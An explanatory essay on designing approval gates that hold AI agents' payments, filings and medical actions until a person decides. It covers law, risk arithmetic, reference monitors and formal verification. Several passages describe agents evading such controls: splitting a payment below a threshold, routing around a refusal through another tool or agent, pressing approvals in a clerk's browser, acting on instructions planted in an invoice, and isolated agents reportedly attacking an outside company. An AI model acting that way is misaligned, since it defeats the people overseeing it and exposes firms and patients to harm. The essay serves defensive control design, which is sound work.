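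The Court read "decision" broadly, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant much as a refusal would. The Court also reasoned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

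The judgment applies well beyond credit bureaus. A hospital or insurer that buys a risk score and adds an approval button may still have an automated decision if its staff nearly always follow the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A high agreement rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers who study every file will still agree most of the time with a score that is usually right. A firm needs other evidence that its reviewers work through the cases, such as records of what they opened and why they disagreed with the score.

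### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions, in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A firm applying this test must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

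The British Act is also more permissive than the GDPR. It lets firms make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, let them comment on and challenge the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. A British lender can therefore often choose whether a person approves a decision before it takes effect, but if it automates the decision, it must offer human intervention afterwards.

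California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test of the three. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, employment and healthcare. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A clerk who has that authority but sees only the score would not meet the test.

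Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must notify people before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover fewer banks and hospitals than their wording suggests, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws already protect.

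In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in fields including lending, insurance, healthcare and legal services. It provided for an appeal after an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and in its 2026 session considered a narrower replacement planned to start on 1 January 2027. Both versions place human review after the decision, so neither requires the decision to wait for a person. A firm with customers in Colorado should check which version applies to a decision before designing the appeal process.

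### Ranking actions by risk

Where no rule requires approval, a firm can rank the system's actions by the consequences of getting them wrong. Article 7 of the AI Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, offers a starting point. It lists what the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list, including how severe the harm could be, whether it could affect many people and how easily someone could reverse it. A firm should also consider how likely someone is to notice a mistake, since no one can decide to reverse it until then.

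The ranking sorts actions into four classes. Under "automatic", the software acts and logs what it did. Under "notify", it acts and immediately tells someone who can undo the action. Under "approve", the action waits for a person. Under "forbid", the AI system cannot take the action, although a person may still take it by another route.

1. List every action the system has the technical means to take, including actions nobody expects it to take.
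2. Put an action under "approve" if a law, professional rule or contract requires a person's approval. If only a person may perform it, put it under "forbid".
3. Forbid any action that would weaken the controls, such as changing the system's own permissions or editing the approval log. Also forbid actions that no available reviewer is able to judge.
4. Put an action under "approve" if a mistake could seriously harm someone's health, livelihood or legal rights and nobody could fully undo it.
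5. For the remaining actions, estimate the cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of checking.

Step 5 needs four estimates, one for each factor. Let *h* be the harm to each person affected, *n* the number of people, *d* the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time, and *r* the share of the harm that the firm can then undo. The damage left after any repair is, on average,

*L* = *nh*(1 − *dr*).

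Reversibility and detection enter as a product, so a fully reversible mistake that nobody notices does as much damage as an irreversible one.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *k* the cost of one review, including the cost of waiting. Approval is worth having when the expected loss it prevents, *pcL*, is greater than *k*. If the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, is still greater than the action's value to the firm, the action belongs under "forbid".

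Notification only raises the chance of detection, from *d* to *d*′, so it saves *pnhr*(*d*′ − *d*) on average. If an action is irreversible, *r* is zero and notifying someone does not reduce the harm from that action.

Suppose the insurer's invoice agent has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and the insurer uses the 95% upper bound of 0.1% as a cautious value for *p*. Staff notice half of all wrong payments in time to recover 60% of the money. A wrong payment of $20,000 therefore loses the insurer an average of 20,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = $14,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × 14,000 = $12.60 per payment. If a review costs $3, the payment should wait for approval.

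For a payment of $200, the same review saves about 13 cents, which is less than the $3 it costs. Approval breaks even at a payment of 3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about $4,760. For the $200 payment, an automatic email to the account manager that raises detection from 50% to 90% saves about 5 cents, which may still be more than the email costs.

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the agent makes ten times as many errors, the break-even point falls to about $476. A firm should redo the calculation with its own records once it has some, and again whenever it changes models.

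The number of people affected is the easiest input to get wrong. One letter affects one patient, but an AI system that misreads a coverage rule will misread it every time. If the insurer sends 1,000 letters a week and audits them every four weeks, a systematic error could reach 4,000 patients before anyone checks. For such errors, *n* should be the number of people whose cases the system will handle before someone is likely to notice the mistake.

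### Six actions from three sectors

The table applies the procedure to two actions each from healthcare, finance and legal work.

| Action | Can the firm undo a mistake? | Worst likely harm | Who would notice? | People affected | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's agent moves a routine check-up | Yes, while slots remain | A short delay in care | The patient, on getting the message | One | Notify |
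| A health insurer's system refuses to pay for a scan | The letter, but not the missed care | An untreated illness | Perhaps nobody, unless the patient appeals | One, or thousands if the error is systematic | Approve |
| A bank's system holds a suspicious card payment | Yes, within minutes | A failed purchase | The customer, at once | One | Notify |
| A trading firm's agent raises its own trading limit | The limit, but not the trades | The firm's collapse | Perhaps nobody before the losses | Staff, clients and trading partners | Forbid |
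| A law firm's agent saves a new draft in the client's file | Yes, if the old version remains | Wasted time | The next lawyer who opens the file | One client | Automatic |
| A law firm's agent files a motion in court | Only in part, once the judge has read it | A damaged case and sanctions | The opponent, probably | One client | Approve |

Requiring a person to approve a hold on a card payment would do harm, because a fraudulent payment would go through while the hold awaited approval. The bank can release a wrong hold more easily than it can recover stolen money, so the system should place the hold first, then notify the customer and a member of staff.

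The court filing is the opposite case. The opponent's lawyers have every reason to look for an invented precedent and will probably find it, but only after the judge has read the motion, when the firm can undo little of the damage. Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign the motion anyway.

Several of these classes depend on a condition the software must check. Moving a check-up is minor unless the patient is waiting for a cancer follow-up. The hospital should take that fact from a field in the record, not from the agent's opinion that the appointment is routine. Otherwise the agent decides which of its own actions need approval, as in the arrangement Overman and Bayati studied.

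### Splitting one large action into small ones

Suppose the insurer rounds its break-even point up and requires approval for every payment of $5,000 or more. If the agent pays a fraudulent $20,000 invoice in five parts of $4,000, each part stays below the threshold, and the full amount goes out without a person seeing any of it.

The threshold fails because the calculation treated each payment as a separate risk. Reviewing one $4,000 payment saves $2.52 on average, less than the $3 it costs. But the five parts belong to the same invoice, so they are all fraudulent or all genuine. If the reviewer of the first part could see the whole invoice, that single $3 review would protect the full $20,000 and save $12.60 on average.

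An agent can split an invoice without intending to deceive anyone. It may find that a $20,000 payment is held while smaller ones go through, and then split the invoice simply to finish its task. An honest supplier may also ask for instalments.

American banks have long dealt with the same trick. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits. Banks must therefore add up the deposits they know one person has made in a business day, and federal law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report.

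The insurer can do the same by adding up what it has paid each supplier without approval over the past 30 days. A new payment waits if it would bring the total to $5,000 or more. The first $4,000 part then goes through, but the second waits for a clerk because it would bring the total to $8,000.

That rule still fails if the agent pays ten invented suppliers $4,000 each. The insurer also needs a daily limit on the total the agent can pay without approval, say $25,000 across all suppliers. This caps what the insurer can lose in a day through unreviewed payments, though it doesn't prevent fraud. On busy days the limit will stop honest payments too, so the insurer has to weigh the possible loss against the time clerks spend reviewing payments.

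Limits that don't involve money have the same weakness. A rule that requires approval to delete more than 100 records at once doesn't stop an agent from deleting them one at a time. A hospital might let software adjust a drug dose by up to 10% without a doctor's approval. Eight increases of 10% would each obey that rule, but together they would more than double the dose (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). The hospital can prevent this by measuring each change against the last dose a doctor approved instead of the last dose the software set.

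## Building a gate that holds whatever the AI system does

A hospital bills the insurer $48,000, and the invoice agent prepares the payment. The amount is above the $5,000 threshold, so a clerk must approve it. The gate has to hold the money back until then, even if the agent has lost its instructions, misread them, or picked up new ones from text in the invoice. Computer scientists worked out most of the necessary design in the 1970s for computers shared by several people.

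### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with US Air Force computers that people with different security clearances used at the same time. Any user could write a program, and some users might be hostile. Only the operating system kept one user's program out of another user's files. It had more than 100,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and attackers kept finding flaws in it.

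Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions:

- It always runs, for every program, including the operating system itself.
- Nobody can tamper with it, because an altered check guarantees nothing.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it is correct.

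In the insurer's case, the agent is the untrusted program and the payment gate is the monitor. Every payment must pass through the gate. The agent must not be able to change the gate's code, its list of approvers or its stored approvals. The gate should do little more than compare a few fields and should contain no language model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines agents as if they were operating systems, points out that a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls. A fraudulent invoice that the agent quotes could then influence the check.

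*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned this kind of thinking into design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. At the insurer, a script that resends failed payments after an outage must therefore also go through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Many agent products reuse earlier approvals through an "always allow" button, which Wang and colleagues note silently widens what the agent may do without asking.

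Another of their principles is to list what the system permits instead of what it forbids. Either list will contain mistakes, but omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. If somebody forgets to permit a legitimate type of payment, the gate refuses it and a supplier soon complains, whereas if somebody forgets to forbid a dangerous type, the money goes out and perhaps nobody notices.

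### Leaving the agent without a way to pay

The builder's first job is to find every release point. It is better to start with the money and ask what can move it than to start with the agent's list of tools, which shows only the routes that somebody intended. The insurer might find that its bank accepts instructions through an automated connection, an uploaded file and a website, and that two departments hold payment cards. Tracing each payment on the last three months of bank statements back to its origin should reveal some routes that people have forgotten.

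Next, the builder takes away the agent's credentials for the systems it acts on. A credential is a password, key or certificate that shows a system who is making a request. Only the enforcement point should hold the credential for the bank, because an agent that has it can bypass the gate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes this arrangement for agents that manage cloud computing systems. Every route for changing those systems accepts only the credentials of the broker, the paper's name for its enforcement point. The insurer's agent would keep one credential, which lets it submit proposals to the gate.

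The bank should cancel the agent's existing key and issue a new one directly to the gate. Deleting the key from the agent's settings is not enough, because copies may survive in logs, old files or the agent's saved notes. The agent should not have access to the approvers' credentials either, since an agent working in a logged-in clerk's browser can press the approval button itself.

Even without credentials, the agent may have other ways to cause the same effect. It could change the hospital's account number in the supplier file, so that a payment the clerk later approves goes to the wrong account. It could also ask another agent that still has access to the bank, or email the accounts department to request a manual payment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a method for specifying agents, illustrated with constructed examples, and two of its rules are useful here. An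 agent may not get round a refusal by using another tool or agent. When one agent delegates work to another, software outside both determines the second agent's permissions, which can never exceed the first agent's. The insurer should also gate changes to supplier accounts as strictly as payments, and send manual payments through the same approval.

### One payment of $48,000

The table follows the hospital's payment through the gate. It describes normal operation and leaves out administrators, who can often change more.

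| Step | What the gate stores | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Payee, account number, amount, invoice, and who gave the agent the task | Nobody; a correction counts as a new proposal |
| Pending state | The status "waiting" and the deadline for a decision | Only the gate |
| Display | A copy of what the clerk's screen showed | Nobody |
| Decision | Approval or rejection, the clerk's identity, the time and the expiry | Nobody can edit it; the clerk can withdraw it before execution |
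| Execution | A mark that this payment has used the approval, and a unique payment reference | Only the gate, once |
| Record | Every earlier entry and the bank's confirmation | Nobody; the gate can only add entries |

The agent submits the supplier's identifier, the amount and the invoice number. The gate takes the account number from the supplier file, not from the agent, and checks that the insurer has not already paid the invoice.

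Allow and deny are not enough for this payment, which needs a third result. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a software vendor's design, write it as

Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ),

where *q* is the request, Π the firm's policies, *d* the decision and Γ a set of obligations that come with it. Here *d* is "allow" and Γ contains "approval by a clerk", so the gate holds the payment until a clerk has approved it. Because the rule belongs to the firm's policies and not to the agent's code, it stays in force when the firm changes agents.

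The gate then saves the pending proposal in a database that survives a restart, since the clerk may take hours to answer. Agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, often manage the pause inside the agent's own run instead. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that one of them, LangGraph, reruns the interrupted step from the beginning once the person has answered, repeating anything the step did before the pause. If the step paid a small fee before requesting approval for the $48,000, the insurer would pay the fee twice.

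The clerk's screen should take the payee and amount from the stored proposal and show the original invoice beside them. It can include the agent's explanation, labelled with its source. Song treats the screen as part of the system's specification and forbids it from presenting results as more certain than the underlying system can support. For example, if the search for duplicate invoices crashed, the screen must report that the search failed, not that it found no duplicates.

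The clerk approves or rejects the payment through a personal login, and the decision goes to the gate without passing through the agent. If the clerk rejects the payment, the gate has to tell the agent. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that holds agents' outgoing actions, explains that an uninformed agent would carry on as if the action had taken place. The insurer's agent might mark the invoice as paid and write to the hospital as if it were settled.

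Just before sending the payment, the gate compares the outgoing instruction with the one the clerk approved, to catch changes made after approval. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this check to agents that work through web pages. Its software records the recipient and amount at approval and checks them again at dispatch. If either has changed, the software cancels the action and shows the approval request again.

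The gate marks the approval as used and sends the instruction with its unique reference. If the connection fails at that moment, the bank may or may not have received the instruction, so the gate must look up the reference at the bank before resending it.

The next morning, a simple program matches the bank's statement against the gate's log. If the statement shows a payment with no approval in the log, money has left by a route the builder missed.

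### What makes an approval valid

One click should authorise one payment, in the form the clerk saw, for a limited time. Let *x* be the proposal on the clerk's screen and *y* the instruction about to leave at time *s*. The gate stores *H*(*x*), a fingerprint that a standard algorithm computes from the content of *x*. Changing one digit of *x* changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different content with the same one. The gate sends *y* only if all of these hold:

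1. *H*(*y*) = *H*(*x*).
2. No earlier payment has used this approval.
3. *s* ≤ *t* + *T*, where *t* is the time of approval and *T* is how long an approval lasts.
4. The approver is entitled to approve *y* at time *s*.
5. The approver is neither the agent nor the person who gave the agent the task.

The builder has to decide what goes into *x*. If it contains the hospital's name but not its account number, somebody can change the account after the approval and the fingerprints will still match. The design in *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) ties an approval to particular versions of the context, rules, software components, input and output, and cancels it if any of them changes before the action. Zabolotnii tested the design on synthetic cases, not in a deployed system. In 18 scripted scenarios, the full design always gave the intended result, while a variant that ignored changes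 to the context or policy did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote the scenarios to exercise the design's own rules, so the counts don't measure how often the problem would arise in practice.

Including too much in *x* also causes trouble. If the fingerprint covers the hospital's telephone number, correcting the number cancels the approval. Clerks who must approve the same payment again after every trivial correction may stop reading what they approve.

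Allowing each approval to be used only once protects the insurer when the agent resubmits a request after a network error, which could otherwise release a second $48,000. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the software checks that the approval is unused and claims it in one indivisible operation before the first irreversible step. If these were separate operations, two copies of the gate running at the same time could both find the approval unused and both pay.

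The time limit matters because facts change: by next week, the hospital may have corrected its bill. An approval need not lapse when the clerk goes home, and in Zabolotnii's design it remains valid after the reviewer leaves the queue. But if the clerk loses authority, for example because the insurer suspends them on suspicion of fraud, condition 4 blocks every payment they have approved that the gate has not yet sent.

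Condition 5 follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. A claims manager who tells the agent to pay the hospital and then approves the payment holds both keys.

Requiring every condition to hold is stricter than adding up risk signals and blocking whatever scores too high. Zabolotnii examined a scoring rule from a vendor's documentation that gives three warning signals weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks at a total of 0.6, so no signal can trigger a block alone. In a test on constructed cases, the rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. Zabolotnii also proves that scoring is equivalent to requiring every check to pass only when any one signal is enough to block, which means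 the threshold can be no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. The proof covers yes-or-no signals that each sometimes fire alone. With a higher threshold, a supplier's good payment history could make up for a missing approval.

### When nobody answers

The clerk may be ill or too busy to decide before the deadline. The gate then needs a rule for what happens next.

| Rule | What happens at the deadline | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
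|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The gate cancels the proposal | Actions that go stale, such as a trade at yesterday's price | The firm misses something it had to do |
| Hold | The proposal keeps waiting | Actions that lose little by waiting, such as routine invoices | People forget it, or approve it on old facts |
| Escalate | The gate sends it to another authorised person | Actions with a legal or medical deadline | The second person knows the case less well or is also away |

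A firm can combine these rules. For the hospital's payment, the gate might escalate the request to the finance manager after one day and refuse it after five. Approving the request automatically at the deadline would turn the gate into what Baum and Laux call a switch. Zabolotnii's design rules this out by making the action wait or stop if a required review misses its deadline. The design also checks in advance whether a qualified reviewer can answer in time, and doesn't treat a request as under review if nobody can.

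Zabolotnii records "timed out" and "rejected" as different outcomes, which helps with diagnosis. Many rejections may mean that the agent is making poor proposals, and many timeouts that the firm has too few reviewers.

Failing closed is safe only when doing nothing is safe. A late payment may cost the insurer a fee, but a patient can deteriorate while an AI system's antibiotic order waits for a doctor. Zabolotnii lists delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers among the harms that a fail-closed policy can cause. The gate should still block the order until a doctor approves it, so the hospital needs another way to treat the patient, such as alerting a named doctor who can examine the patient and prescribe directly.

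Legal deadlines determine when a gate must escalate. California's limit for urgent requests is 72 hours, so if the backup physician may need 24 hours, the gate must escalate by hour 48. If there is a second backup who may also need 24 hours, the first escalation must happen by hour 24.

### Inside the agent, in front of its tools, or at the bank

A gate is easiest to add inside the agent's own software, because many frameworks include an approval pause that takes little code. Khan tested six open-source frameworks. One, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after a tool has run. The other five can pause before an action: LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work, and an action running in parallel went ahead. If the agent proposed the $48,000 payment together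 with an email telling the hospital the money was on its way, the email could go out while the clerk was still reading the invoice.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that came after the gate did. The flaw causes harm only if a model proposes actions in parallel with the approval request. Live models did so in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in all 215 the actions took effect during the pause. On a benchmark of more realistic retail tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so they did not trigger the flaw.

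A gate that runs as a separate gateway in front of the agent's tools does not depend on how the framework handles pauses. Khan built one that holds each action until a person decides and cancels it if the person says no. In tests, it blocked every violation, provided that no action bypassed it, and added about a millisecond per action.

Khan's gateway is a reference implementation. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway in daily use on a platform that helps companies run chains of stores. The gateway is the agents' only route to their tools. It checks the format of each request, the user's permissions, which brands and locations the action would affect, how risky it is, and whether it repeats an earlier action. Risky actions wait in a pending state that survives restarts. Over four weeks and 537 tasks, Pan and Hou measured a 0.5% rate of high-risk operations going ahead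 without review, compared with 12.8% for a single agent without these controls.

Pan and Hou also call bypassing the gateway "architecturally impossible". That can be true even though some risky operations escaped review, because the gateway holds only operations that the system classifies as risky. The system classifies them partly with a language model, which initially misclassified about 3.4% of tasks. Much of the protection also came from a second model that reviews proposals before they reach the gateway. Without that reviewer, the rate rose to 6.3% even with the gateway in place. The insurer's fixed $5,000 threshold does not depend on a model's judgement.

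The gate can also sit in the system of record, where the act takes legal or practical effect. A bank can require two people to approve any large payment from a business account. A hospital's ordering system can refuse unsigned prescriptions, and a court's filing system can accept documents only from a lawyer's account. A gate there covers routes that the builder overlooked, as long as they end in the same system. But the firm may have little control over that system's rules, and the bank sees the amount and payee but not the invoice. A court's system also can't distinguish a lawyer from an AI agent that has the lawyer's password.

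For the $48,000 payment, the insurer can use both a gateway and the bank's controls. The gateway shows the clerk the invoice and collects the approval. The bank accepts automated instructions only from the gateway, and its two-person rule for large payments provides a second check if the gateway has a bug.

### What a sound gate still misses

People who read an AI system's text can pass it on outside the system. A lawyer can copy a draft into a private email, photograph the screen, or read the draft to a client over the telephone. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over information after its release as a separate goal, and found that few computer systems attempted it and those that did were incomplete. A law firm that gates only court filings has no gate on advice. To control advice, it would have to hold back the draft before the lawyer sees it, or rely on the lawyer to follow the firm's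 rules.

A gate can also miss actions that nobody listed. If it refuses everything outside its list, it will stop an unknown tool, but a permitted tool may have many uses. An agent with permission to send email can accept a settlement offer, and an agent with permission to run programs can do almost anything. The builder can narrow the tool, for example by letting the agent send only a standard request for missing notes to the doctor named on the claim.

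Adding content checks helps less than a builder might hope. Zabolotnii had another company's model write test cases for a gate on a coding agent, without showing it the gate. The gate let through 16 of 62 harmful changes of kinds that its checks should have caught.

An administrator must also be able to repair the gate, and can usually switch it off, add an approver or edit the database, so the agent should never run under an administrator's account. Pan and Hou's platform lets trusted users override the reviewing model's block with one click, and lets administrators lower a task's level of scrutiny. Such overrides keep work moving when a check is wrong, but they also let an action skip its normal review. The insurer can require a second administrator for any change to the rules, make emergency access expire after an hour, and copy the log to a system that the gate's administrators cannot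 edit.

Finally, a team may assume a boundary that doesn't exist, as Jason Lemkin's team did between its development and production data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and attacked an outside company. To test its own boundary, the insurer can use the agent's account to try to send one dollar to a test supplier without approval, by every route on its list, including those it believes it has closed. It should repeat the test whenever somebody changes the network or gives the agent a new tool.

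## Proving and testing that the gate halts

The insurer's gate now holds the hospital's $48,000 until a clerk decides. A regulator or auditor may ask how the insurer knows that the gate always will. The insurer can answer partly with a mathematical proof, because the gate is a small program with a precise rule. The insurer also has to test the proof's assumptions and keep records that outsiders can check.

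### The rule in symbols

Every outgoing payment must have an earlier approval from a person entitled to give it. The approval must match the payment's content, must not have expired, and must not have been used to release any other payment.

Let *E* be the set of executed payments and *A* the set of approvals. A payment *e* leaves at time *s*(*e*), and a person *p*(*a*) gives approval *a* at time *t*(*a*). *H* is the fingerprint of the content, *T* is how long an approval lasts, and *P*(*e*) is the set of people entitled to approve *e* when it leaves. The invariant is that a function *f* from *E* to *A* exists such that, for every *e* in *E*, with *a* = *f*(*e*),

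*t*(*a*) < *s*(*e*) ≤ *t*(*a*) + *T*,  *H*(*a*) = *H*(*e*),  *p*(*a*) ∈ *P*(*e*),

and *f*(*e*) ≠ *f*(*e*′) for any two different payments *e* and *e*′. The last condition prevents one approval from covering two payments.

The gate checks nearly the same conditions before it sends a payment, but *E* contains every payment the agent causes, including any that never passed through the gate. A forgotten route to the bank can therefore break the invariant even when the gate works correctly.

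Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, asks that every real side effect match exactly one log entry marked as approved and executed, and that every such entry match a real side effect. The second requirement catches a payment that the log records as made but the hospital never received.

### What a model checker finds

A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system, works out every situation the system can reach, and tests the invariant in each one. If the invariant fails, the checker prints the steps that led there, which can include sequences that ordinary tests miss because nobody thought of them.

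Lamport's *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* describes how an Amazon engineer used this method on DynamoDB, the company's database service. The engineer wrote the design in TLA+, Lamport's mathematical language. The checker found a fault that could lose data, and the shortest sequence of events leading to it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it.

The insurer's gate is much simpler. A payment starts as *proposed* and becomes *pending* once the gate saves it. It can then become *approved*, *rejected* or *expired*. An approved payment becomes *executed* when the gate sends it and the bank confirms, or *expired* if the gate doesn't send it in time.

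The description must also include the payment's current content (A, the original, or B, an altered version), the content the clerk approved (none, A or B), and how many times the bank has paid (0, 1 or 2). The checker therefore has at most 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations to consider.

Suppose the builder's first version marks approval on the payment's record, lets staff correct that record at any time, and resends an approved payment if no confirmation arrives. The checker would find two ways to break the invariant.

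| Step | Content edited after approval | One approval used twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes A, and the gate saves it as pending | The agent proposes A, and the gate saves it as pending |
| 2 | The clerk approves A | The clerk approves A |
| 3 | Somebody changes the account number, which turns A into B | The gate sends A, and the bank pays |
| 4 | The gate finds the approval mark and sends B | The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the status stays "approved" |
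| 5 | The bank pays B, which nobody approved | The gate sends A again, and the bank pays twice |

Comparing fingerprints before sending prevents the edited payment only if the gate sends the same copy it compared. If the gate rereads the record after the comparison to build the instruction, the checker will find a longer sequence in which the edit falls between the comparison and the second read.

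To prevent the double payment, the gate can mark the approval as used before it sends anything. However, if it then crashes before sending the instruction, the hospital never gets its money. The invariant still holds because no unapproved payment has left, but the design needs a seventh state, "sent, unconfirmed". A gate that restarts in this state looks up the payment at the bank, as it does after a lost connection.

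The number of combinations grows quickly, from 108² = 11,664 with two payments to more than 10²⁰ with ten. Engineers therefore check small versions of a system. These checks are still useful because many faults, including the two above, can appear with a single payment. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) reports such a check on a design for controlling agents. The model had three possible actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and an escalation), and none of its 324 reachable states permitted a forbidden action. The result covers only that small configuration, not a hospital's full range of drugs and rules.

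Other tools can prove a statement for any number of payments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used one called Tamarin on a gateway they had built. They proved that, under three stated hypotheses, an approval releases only the action it names, and only once. When they dropped any of the hypotheses, Tamarin found an attack.

All these results apply to a description of the gate, and the gate's code may differ from it. When asked how they know that their code matches the design they checked, Amazon's engineers answer that "we do not know". *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes two ways Amazon's cloud business has since narrowed the gap. One tool compares the logs of running systems with the behaviour that the description allows. For Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, the team proved properties of an actual implementation.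 It then ran the same inputs through that implementation and the faster one that customers use, and checked for differences.

A proof also doesn't cover parts of a system that nobody described in the model. In October 2025 a defect in the software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses took down the database in one region, along with many companies' services. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reconstructs the fault as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. The earlier check had covered how DynamoDB copies data and recovers from failures, but not how customers' computers find it.

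### Why the proof is about the gate and not the agent

No general method can prove that the agent itself never pays without asking, though such a proof would be more reassuring. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no checker can be right about every agent, using an argument that also applies to payments. Suppose a vendor sells a checker that reads any agent's code and reports whether the agent could ever pay without approval. A programmer can write an agent that runs the checker on its own code and then contradicts the verdict. The agent pays without approval if the verdict is "never" and always asks if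 it is "possibly", so the checker is wrong in both cases.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program halts, especially a short one written with proof in mind, such as the gate. Checking one language model is also possible in principle if it reads a limited amount of text and runs for a limited time, because every input could be tried. But a message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs, more than 10²⁴⁰, which is far too many to try.

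In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a related limit for very general AI systems. No algorithm can certify that they behave safely while being infallible, complete and tractable all at once. A verifier can still be useful without one of these properties, for instance if it returns "don't know" for most systems.

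*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends dividing the work accordingly. Formal methods can verify the fixed controls around a model, including that nothing executes without authorisation and that delegating a task never adds permissions, but they can't verify the model's open-ended reasoning. The insurer can verify these controls by telling the model checker to assume that the agent may make any proposal at any time. Unlike a clean test record, that proof remains valid when the insurer replaces the language model.

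### Rules that a gate can enforce

Even a perfect gate can't enforce every rule a firm might want. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so by a specific step, and nothing later can repair the violation. "No payment leaves without approval" is a safety property, because the first unapproved payment breaks it permanently.

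A monitor can never establish that the rule "a clerk will answer every proposal" has been broken, because however long a hospital's payment has been waiting, the clerk could still answer in the next minute. This rule is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement that a clerk answer into a safety property, but the gate still can't enforce it. If the clerk must answer within 24 hours, the gate can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent it, since, as Schneider points out, no monitor can stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. The gate can block a payment, but it can only observe the passing of time and whether the clerk has answered.

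The insurer needs a rule about something the gate controls, such as "No payment leaves after its deadline unless a clerk approved it in time". The gate enforces this by refusing any payment still unapproved at its deadline. The gate can also enforce the other half of provable halting, that no gated action begins more than *D* after a stop order, because it controls when those actions begin, as long as the order reaches it.

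Forbidding more never violates a safety property, as Schneider also notes, so a gate that refuses every payment satisfies the invariant. The insurer should set a separate target for getting work done, such as a decision on 99% of proposals within a day, and measure how often it meets that target.

A monitor of this kind can't enforce some rules, because a single run doesn't show whether the program has broken them. Schneider's example is a rule about what people can infer from a system's behaviour, since what they can infer depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. A rule that a patient's ethnicity must not affect a denial has the same form, so the insurer has to compare many patients' cases to check it.

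### AI systems that halt by design

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but object to leaving the AI system itself unproved. They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties rather than try to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. In particular, they say every system should be guaranteed to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

Melo and colleagues suggest several mechanisms. A counter can force the system into its final state once it has used up its steps. The counter has to cover the whole agent, because a model that always finishes its answer may still run forever inside an agent's loop. A judge function can check each output against a formal statement of what is acceptable and replace a bad output with a harmless one. They also propose a reward that shrinks the longer the system runs.

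Melo and colleagues' argument is sound within its limits. If a system's inputs and steps are finite, a computer could in principle answer questions about its behaviour. They acknowledge that finding those answers may still take impossibly long, and that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned with what people want.

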